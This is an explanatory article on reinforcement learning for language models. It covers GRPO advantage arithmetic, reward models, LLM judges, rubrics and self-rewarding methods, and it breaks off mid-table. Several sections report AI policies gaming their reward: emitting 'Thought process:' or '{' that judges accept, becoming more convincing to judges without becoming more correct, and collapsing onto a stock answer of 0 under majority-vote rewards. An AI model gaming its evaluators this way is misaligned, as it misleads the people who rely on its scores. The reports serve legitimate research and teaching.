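# Levels of autonomy in AI self-improvement: which parts of training people still control

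## The parts of a learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and an update rule adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to predict text. It has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. In this loop, people write the tasks, build the software in which the model acts, and either judge the results or supply the answers that a program checks them against. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading training methods by how much of that work people must keep doing while training runs.

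### From task to update

When a model practises competition mathematics, each problem is a *task*. The *task distribution* determines how often the training software draws each kind of problem from its collection. The *environment* is whatever the model acts on and gets a response from. A problem answered in plain text involves almost no environment. If the model can run code or submit a proof to a proof checker, the environment includes those programs and their output.

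Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions based on its input so far. One complete answer, including its reasoning, is an *attempt* (usually called a "rollout" in technical papers). The policy samples its words from those probabilities, so eight attempts at the same problem will usually differ, and some may be right and others wrong. The *reward* is a number attached to an attempt, such as 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *update* then changes the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities.

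Yang and colleagues write the goal of the whole procedure as one expression, the expected reward:

J(θ) = 𝔼 [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with q ~ Π, s₀ ~ ρ₀(· | q), τ ~ p_θ(· | s₀, ℰ)

The part after "with" describes how an attempt is generated. The software draws a task q from the task distribution Π, and the task leads to a starting situation s₀. The policy, with parameters θ, then acts in the environment ℰ to produce an attempt τ, which is a sequence of situations sₜ and actions aₜ. Inside the brackets, R scores each step, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over tasks, starting situations and attempts, and the goal of training is to find the θ that maximizes this average. A maths problem answered in one go has a single step, with γ set to 1, so the sum reduces to one reward per attempt. An agent that repairs software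 acts many times and usually sees only part of its environment, so training also requires a way to determine which early actions deserve credit for a late result.

Reward and experience are separate terms in the expression. R is inside the brackets, while Π and ℰ are outside and determine which situations the average covers. A developer can therefore replace a human marker with a program and keep every problem, or keep the program and let a model write new problems. The choice of update rule does not determine who supplies either one. In practice, reward and experience are not quite independent, because a new maths problem is useless for training until something can mark attempts at it, and often that means somebody has to attach an answer.

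### Reward from preferences, reward from a program

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, such as two explanations of the same proof, and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to those choices and then train the policy against its scores, so people don't have to read each new attempt. But the scores only approximate people's judgments, and a policy trained hard enough against them will find answers that the reward model overrates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a mathematics model, describes the usual precaution, a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a fixed reference model, normally the model that training started from.

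Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the fitted model with a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs tests on generated code. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes preference tuning as teaching taste against a learned judge, and RLVR as teaching judgement against a program.

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, illustrates the preparation this takes. The team collected problems from the web and from competition sites. The answers came in many formats, which makes automatic comparison error-prone, so the team had a language model rewrite the questions until every answer was an integer. For example, a problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c was changed to ask for a + b + c. The final dataset has 17,000 problems,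 and a rule gives +1 for an answer that matches the stored integer and −1 for anything else. The rule checks only the final answer, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right integer also gets +1.

### The GRPO update, worked through

A raw reward is a poor guide to how much an update should change the policy. A right answer is very informative if the policy nearly always fails the problem, but adds nothing new if the policy always solves it. Update rules therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the difference is the *advantage*. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates its baseline with an extra network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops this network. The policy attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward of the group becomes the baseline. According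 to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO saves the memory that the extra network would occupy, but people often run it with far more attempts per problem because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

The formula is short:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes 8 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25. Their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two right attempts with weight 1.73 and lowers the probability of the six wrong ones with weight 0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the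 same advantages, because subtracting the mean cancels the shift in the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, so training makes the sound steps in a failed solution less likely along with the bad one. GRPO also discourages large changes to the model in two ways. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, commonly 20 per cent, further movement in the same direction brings no gain in the objective. The original version also adds a penalty for distance from a reference model, as in RLHF. *DAPO* omits this penalty on the ground that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

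The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A right attempt gets the most weight when it is the only one in its group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general formula for this weight, the square root of the ratio of wrong attempts to right ones, and notes that a lucky guess gets the same large weight as an answer reached by reasoning. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on one problem equals the standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between the average right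 attempt and the average wrong one. The standard deviation, shown in the last column of the table, therefore sets the strength of the update, which is greatest when half the attempts are right.

If all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem does not change the policy. For a policy that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project that trains models to write fast code for graphics chips, calculates that at a success rate of 6 per cent, more than 60 per cent of groups yield no signal. Bay and Yearick applied the same reasoning to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and estimated that 44 per cent of groups of eight would yield no signal. Their estimate uses logged attempts by one fixed model, so the share will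 change as a policy improves during training.

More attempts help up to a point. At a success rate of 10 per cent, all eight attempts in a group fail 43 per cent of the time. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that using sixteen attempts lowers this to about 18 per cent. Harder problems need many more attempts. Bay and Yearick find that getting 95 per cent of the signal an unlimited group would provide takes 11 attempts for a problem solved half the time and 69 for one solved 5 per cent of the time.

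*DAPO* takes a different way out, which its developers call dynamic sampling: draw extra problems, throw away the unanimous groups, and continue until the batch contains only mixed ones. When the team added this as the last of several changes, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 42 to 50 per cent. (The changes went in one after another, so the eight points are what dynamic sampling added on top of the rest. Nobody should read them as its effect in isolation.)

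None of this helps with a problem that the policy cannot solve at all. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with a success rate at or near zero the "dead zone". On its hard set, ordinary GRPO left roughly 65 per cent of the problems with no right answer in sixteen attempts. The paper makes many of those problems learnable by starting the policy partway along a reference solution, but someone or something must first produce that solution.

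*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a benefit of the vanishing advantage. Because only groups with both right and wrong attempts affect the update, GRPO automatically concentrates on problems at the edge of the policy's ability, which the paper calls a natural curriculum. This curriculum is limited to the problems in the collection. As the policy improves, some problems that used to produce mixed results become ones that every attempt gets right, and *DAPO* reports that the share of such problems rose throughout training. A fixed collection therefore gradually runs out of useful problems, and GRPO has no way to add new ones.

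### Where human supply runs short

People are the obvious source of more problems and of more judgements, and on both counts they are too slow.

Training can produce too many attempts for people to judge by hand. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts of up to 1,024 tokens for each of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through the questions would produce some nine million attempts. A year later, *DAPO* allowed 20,480 tokens per attempt and sampled 16 attempts at each of 512 problems in one round, or 8,192 attempts before counting the groups it discarded. A person would need about 137 hours to mark one round at one minute per attempt, and a minute is not enough to follow a solution of that length. Yang and colleagues also observe that once tasks approach or exceed expert level, human evaluators may need help from a model to find the mistakes. A checking program can do the marking for mathematics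 with short answers and for testable code, but not for essays, open-ended questions or long interactions with other software, where several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality depends on context.

New tasks are also scarce. Each RLVR problem needs an answer or a set of tests, and a strong policy needs problems hard enough that only some of its attempts succeed. Few people can write such problems, and they are expensive to hire.

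*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the wider case for training on experience that doesn't come from people. David Silver led much of the work on game-playing programs at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model has already been used in training or soon will be. The next source, they say, must be data that a system generates by interacting with its environment, because only such data can get better as the system does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics, which started with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs and generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker.

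Silver and Sutton make a parallel argument about reward. An expert who scores a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports on it is measuring a consequence. They argue that a system trained on prejudgement cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Both kinds of feedback in the example come from humans, and Silver and Sutton say that human data and experience are not exact opposites. Their distinction is whether the reward follows from what the action did.

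I would not lean too heavily on AlphaProof here, and neither should a reader who wants to know how far the argument carries.

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof with practically no error, so the hundred million proofs show what a system can learn from experience when its answers can already be marked reliably. For health advice or teaching, Silver and Sutton present a sketch of a method in which a reward function combines signals such as resting heart rate or exam results, and users can correct that function over time.

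Yang and colleagues cite the paper as motivation and ask more narrowly which parts of the loop still depend on *continued human provision*, meaning work that people must keep supplying while training runs, not what they built beforehand. The five levels, L0 to L4, track the recurring work of judging attempts and supplying tasks and environments. People can provide the goals, starting data, tools and safety limits at any level.

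## Rewards that rest on human judgement: L0 and L1

At L0, the lowest of the five levels, a person supplies something for every training task: a correct answer, a preference between two outputs, or a verdict on one output. A teacher who marks each essay works at L0. Most RLVR in mathematics is also at L0, although nobody reads the attempts. *DAPO*'s rule can mark any number of attempts at the 17,000 problems whose answers the dataset stores, but somebody has to work out the answer to a new problem before the rule can mark attempts at it.

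Yang and colleagues therefore do not treat automatic scoring alone as enough to move a method out of L0. This placement is disputable, because they also list some rewards computed from reference answers under L2. A method reaches L1 when its evaluator incorporates people's judgements and can score new tasks as well as old ones.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The reward model of RLHF is the oldest evaluator of this kind for language models. Developers usually fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output gets a score r, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one output to the other:

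P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the model currently scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula predicts that people will choose A 82 per cent of the time. Fitting minimizes −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.70 and the gap is corrected about four and a half times as strongly (0.82 against 0.18). Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction because only the gap matters, so a single score can't be read as a grade.

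Standard RLHF can span two levels because Yang and colleagues apply the levels to sources of supervision rather than to whole training pipelines. Each comparison is L0 supervision, since a person judged one particular pair of outputs, and the reward model fitted to those comparisons is an L1 evaluator. As the policy changes, its outputs may no longer resemble those in the original comparisons, and developers then need more L0 comparisons to get scores they can trust.

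Reward models can also score single steps of a solution. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues review, labels these steps without human markers. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the stored answer. If six of eight reach it, the step gets 0.75. The labels still depend on an answer that came with the task.

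### Judges, rubrics and written principles

A developer can also skip the fitting and put the criteria into a prompt for an existing language model, which then serves as the *judge*. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, in which the judge must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and disregard the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The instructions about what to disregard correspond to known biases. According to Yang and colleagues, language-model judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own outputs.

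A *rubric* breaks the standard into separate criteria with weights. In *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for medical advice might give 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for asking about current medication and −4 for stating an unsupported dose. An answer that only recommends urgent care and states an unsupported dose would score (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. The breakdown shows which criteria added or removed points, which a single number from a reward model does not.

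Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early attempt to replace many separate human judgements with a short written list of principles. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, then criticized and rewrote its answers using a principle, and the developers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model used a principle to choose between pairs of answers. The developers trained a reward model on these choices for harmlessness and on human comparisons for helpfulness. The principles are reusable human criteria, so the feedback belongs at L1. Its quality depends on both the principles and the model that applies them.

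### Models that judge their own answers

A reward model fitted once cannot improve while the policy does, and human raters may limit how good it can be. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, responded by using one model as both policy and judge. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them under a judging prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then updates the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces a separate reward model's score with one based on how much more probable the policy makes an answer than a reference model does. The updated model takes both roles in the next round.

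After three rounds of training, a model that started as Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became better at judging, although the loop doesn't train that skill directly, since every preference pair consists of answers.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, added a third role for the same model. The *actor* writes answers, the *judge* writes several judgements of them, and the new *meta-judge* compares pairs of judgements and picks the better one in each. Each round produces preference pairs of answers to train the actor and preference pairs of judgements to train the judge. The team also had to control length, because models trained on AI feedback tend to write longer and longer answers.

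The method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent, according to reading notes on the paper. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the opposing answers and picked the winners, so the gain shows that another language model preferred the trained model's answers more often. The trained judge's verdicts also correlated more closely with those of human judges, which is better evidence about the judging.

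Neither loop needs new human preference labels while it runs. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, and Yang and colleagues note that many such methods keep supervised starting data, human-written prompts or a human-defined judging format. They treat self-trained evaluators as a boundary case between L1 and L2, with the level depending on what evidence the evaluator's judgments still rest on. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods focused on following instructions and did poorly in mathematics, and it has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead.

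### Rewards for empty answers

Training also reinforces an evaluator's mistakes. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across an extreme case when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each output with a reference answer. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

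The team then submitted ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five benchmarks. On one benchmark of mixed subjects, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.5 per cent for Claude 4. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted it only 12 per cent of the time, so larger judges were not always harder to fool. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

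Training on examples of the fault helped. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted almost none of the ten strings, even though they had not appeared in its training data. Its verdicts on ordinary answers still agreed closely with human ones. This training addresses one family of exploits, and a policy may find others.

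### Accurate verifiers that fail in training

Learned verifiers are attractive in mathematics because rules are too rigid. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that common rule-based checkers are right more than 99 per cent of the time when they accept an answer, but reject about 14 per cent of right answers, often because of their format. The team therefore had a small language model recheck each answer the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf model as the rechecker, the trained policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

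Next, they fine-tuned the small model for verification. This made it more accurate on a fixed set of test answers but a worse source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy's answers fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or with long gibberish. The policy's best average was 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone.

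A rare false positive can do a lot of damage because GRPO gives the most weight to a lone accepted attempt, even if that attempt is only "{". A false negative usually just slows learning. Yang and colleagues draw the same contrast from several studies of verifier noise.

A verifier may have a serious flaw that a policy never finds. Huang and colleagues' off-the-shelf model accepted empty symbols in 24 per cent of direct tests, yet the policy trained against it did not exploit this. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) estimates the risk from how often a policy produces a loophole and how often the judge rewards it. In its set-up, a phrase that the policy produces 4 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 10 per cent of the time earns about one reward per training step, or about 300 over 300 steps. That is roughly the number at which a policy had exploited a specially built judge. A training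 run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe for a different policy.

Huang and colleagues had more success with a verifier that outputs a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Nearly all their attacks on it failed, and when they used it to train a policy, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marking throughout training.

### More convincing wrong answers

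Blank spaces and stray brackets are easy to spot once someone looks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied wrong answers that look right. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without access to a solution. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones, and kept the true answers out of training for an independent check. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

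Accuracy was low because Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's written reasoning. A judge can overstate success only on wrong answers, so the gap between its pass rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy. Here the limit was 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the policy mostly fails, which are also the tasks where developers most want it to improve. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the true answer, the judge's pass rate did not inflate, so the inflation came from the judge-based reward, not from DPO.

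Other judges accepted many of the same errors. The table gives the share of the policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted, in one of the three training runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own answers | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all required to accept | 44% | 55% |

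The last row shows a test of an *ensemble*, a common remedy in which several evaluators must agree. Yang and colleagues report that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimization without eliminating it, and Zhou's panel did little better than its strictest member. The three judges jointly accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. When the panel was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted more of them.

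When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's reduced this to 1.2 per cent. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. A stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when used as a training reward, but it did not make the policy more accurate.

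This remedy requires a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy also requires answers that a program can compare, so it does not work for essays or medical advice. And the reward comes from agreement between two models' answers, which is closer to L2 than to a human standard of quality.

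### Rubrics that change during training

For open-ended work, explicit rubrics are the main alternative to an overall score. They leave less to the judge's discretion, but a policy can satisfy every criterion and still miss something the rubric omits. A demanding fixed rubric may also give every early attempt a low score, and once most attempts meet its criteria, it no longer separates good answers from better ones.

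Ding and colleagues train a rubric generator alongside the policy. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. The policy's reward for each answer is its average score across the rubrics. The generator is rewarded when its rubric spreads out the answers' scores (again measured by standard deviation), covers different aspects of quality, resembles a rubric prepared in advance, and helps the policy revise its answers.

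They trained on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that comes with its own rubrics. These results are for Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Fixed rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Adaptive rubrics tied to the prepared ones | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Adaptive rubrics with no such tie | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

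RaR-Medicine is a second medical test, and FollowBench measures how often a model satisfies every constraint in an instruction. The anchored version did best on all three. These results are tentative because Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in training and evaluation. Given Zhou's results, a higher score from the training judge is not strong evidence of better answers. Even a generator that received no training beat the fixed rubrics, so adaptation accounts for only part of the gain.

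Other projects also keep part of the standard fixed. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate method despite its name, adds new criteria during training but does not change the base rubric, the grader or the checker of proposed criteria. In *EvoLM* (2026), 17 to 20 per cent of the criteria in co-evolved rubrics checked an explicit constraint, such as a word to avoid, compared with 8 per cent in rubrics from an untrained model. Such criteria are easier to apply consistently, but they favour the qualities that are easiest to check.

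Without the prepared rubrics in the generator's reward, the policy kept most of its gain on the benchmark it trained on but scored well below the original model on the other two (last row of the HealthBench table).

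## Rewards that do not rest on human judgement: L2

Reward models, judges and rubrics all apply somebody's standard of a good answer. At L2, people still supply most of the tasks and environments, but the reward is no longer based mainly on their judgements. Yang and colleagues describe three other sources of evidence for the reward. The first is the policy's own statistics, such as its confidence or the agreement among its attempts. The second is a stored reference answer, which good reasoning should make more probable. The third is an outcome in an environment, such as whether a program passes its tests.

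These kinds of evidence differ in how independent they are of the policy they score. Training can make a policy more confident without making it more accurate, so a reward for confidence can rise while the answers stay wrong. Whether a program crashes, however, does not depend on how confident the policy was when it wrote it.

### Confidence as a reward

Before it produces a token, the policy assigns a probability π(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. *Entropy* measures how widely it spreads them:

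H = −Σᵥ π(v) ln π(v)

Entropy minimization rewards attempts in which the entropy of the policy's token probabilities stays low. With two possible tokens, for example, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has 0.33. EM-RL, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues review, has two versions. One rewards each attempt with the negative sum of its token entropies. The other uses the log-probability of the whole attempt, so the attempts that the policy was already most likely to produce score highest.

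Intuitor, a related method, rewards *self-certainty*. This is the average distance between the policy's probabilities and a uniform distribution U, which treats all tokens alike:

reward = (1/|o|) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the attempt, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. When the model chooses between two tokens, self-certainty is 0 for an even split, 0.51 for a 90–10 split and 1.61 for a 99–1 split. Entropy can't fall below zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the less likely token's probability approaches zero.

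Neither formula uses the right answer. Such rewards can help only if the policy already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and tends to be more confident when it is right. Yang and colleagues therefore think the reported gains in mathematics and programming came from drawing out abilities the model already had.

The gains often don't last. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and others (2025) in which some base models, which have only learned to predict text, improved early and then became overconfident. They began to leave out the transition words that connect steps of reasoning, and their reasoning got worse. Instruction-tuned models often benefited less. A broader analysis by He and others (2026) found the same rise and decline and attributed it to *sharpening*, in which training concentrates probability on outputs the policy already favoured. Sharpening could explain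 both phases. It raises accuracy while the favoured answers are mostly right, but once the policy gives them nearly every time, it can get more reward only by becoming more confident about everything, including its mistakes.

### Majority vote

A vote among the policy's own attempts can stand in for a missing answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled many attempts at each problem, took the most common final answer ŷ as the label, and rewarded each attempt for matching it:

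rᵢ = 1 if yᵢ = ŷ, otherwise 0

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, so called because the method can train on the questions that the model has to answer. Voting across several attempts is usually more accurate than a single attempt, because wrong attempts tend to give many different answers while right ones agree.

Sometimes the wrong attempts agree too. Suppose that five of eight attempts at a problem answer 12, three answer 15, and 15 is right. The vote picks 12. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. GRPO then gives these advantages:

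| Answer | Attempts | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Advantage with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.29 |

The vote has reversed the sign of every advantage. The update makes 12 more likely, which makes the next vote more lopsided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this cycle. A larger vote doesn't help, because more attempts give a better estimate of which answer the policy favours, and here it favours the wrong one. If the policy answers 15 with probability 3/8 and 12 otherwise, 15 wins a vote of eight outright 14 per cent of the time. In a vote of 64, the number that Zuo and colleagues used, it wins less than 2 per cent of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges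 to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

On many problems, though, the favoured answer is right, and the first results were striking. Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested it on the same questions. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were right before and after training. AMC is another American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

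| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (short reasoning) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks other than the one it had trained on. On MATH-500, its results were close to those it got from training on the same questions with the true answers. Gains were much smaller in science than in mathematics. Mistral-Nemo, which is not in the table, fell from 0.8 per cent to zero on AIME.

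The AIME result needs explaining because the vote picked the right answer on only 37 per cent of the problems at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92 per cent of the individual rewards were still correct, which they call a "lucky hit". A wrong attempt deserves a reward of 0 and gets it whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong.

That 92 per cent overstates the quality of the training signal. If two attempts at a problem answer 12 and six give six other answers, and all eight are wrong, the six correctly get 0, so three-quarters of the rewards are correct. But the two attempts that answered 12 each get an advantage of +1.73, and training makes only those two more likely. The useful training signal must come mainly from problems where the most common answer is right but most attempts are wrong. The AIME figures fit this reading, since the final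 40.2 per cent is close to the 37 per cent that the vote got right at the start. On AMC, however, a smaller Qwen model ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score. Votes can improve along with the policy, so the accuracy of the first vote does not limit the final score.

Part of the gain may also come from learning to finish answers and format them correctly, rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 one difficulty level at a time. On the easiest problems, its accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 per cent, and its average attempt shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. A model that fails three-quarters of the easiest problems at such length is probably not finishing, or not stating its answer in a form the software can read. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3 to 39.2 per cent.

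### Collapse under prolonged voting

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) ran a majority-vote reward for longer and tested the model on problems outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem sets, with 32 attempts per problem, and averaged its accuracy over AMC and two years of AIME. On the MATH training set and older AIME problems, training with the majority vote did about as well as training with true answers. On the 17,000 problems of *DAPO*, accuracy at first rose just as fast, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued beyond two passes through the data.

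The reward jumped at the moment of collapse. The policy had begun to write essentially random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question. This is *reward hacking*, gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers intended. The reward depends only on whether the policy's answers agree with each other, so a policy can maximize it by giving the same answer to every question.

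*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two attempts by Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of this kind of training on science problems. One problem asks how to prepare a sucrose solution, and the model correctly calculates that the solution needs 68.4 grams. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model correctly derives τ₀/k. In both attempts, the model then gives 0 as its final answer and receives full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports models answering 0 after correct steps, so the collapse can make final answers wrong while the reasoning is still correct.

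The vote also offers no way back, because a unanimous group yields no signal.

Several methods make agreement harder to achieve by default. *Co-rewarding* compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it, and training remained stable where three simpler self-rewarding methods collapsed. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when the consensus is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out other answers. Both still take all their evidence from models' own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks the votes with an external tool, which can overturn a popular error. Shafayat and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. That set is an *external anchor*, evidence kept outside the training loop for checking the loop's own signals.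 People have to supply the known answers, but checking requires far fewer of them than training would.

### Reasoning that makes a known answer more likely

A stored reference answer prevents this kind of collapse, because agreeing on 0 earns nothing when the reference is 68.4. RLVR uses a rule to compare the final answer with the reference, but this is unreliable when the answer is a sentence or a paragraph. The methods in this group instead let the policy write its reasoning z for a question q, then measure how probable the reference answer y* is after that reasoning.

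VeriFree uses the probability directly:

R = π(y* | q, z)

RLPR averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens and subtracts the average they would have without the reasoning:

R = (1/|y*|) Σᵢ [ π(y*ᵢ | q, z, earlier tokens) − π(y*ᵢ | q, earlier tokens) ]

NOVER ranks the attempts in a group by *perplexity* and rewards the lowest. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it is low when a model predicts the text well.

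Suppose the reference has three tokens. After one attempt's reasoning, their probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and without the reasoning they would be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The methods then score the attempt as follows:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
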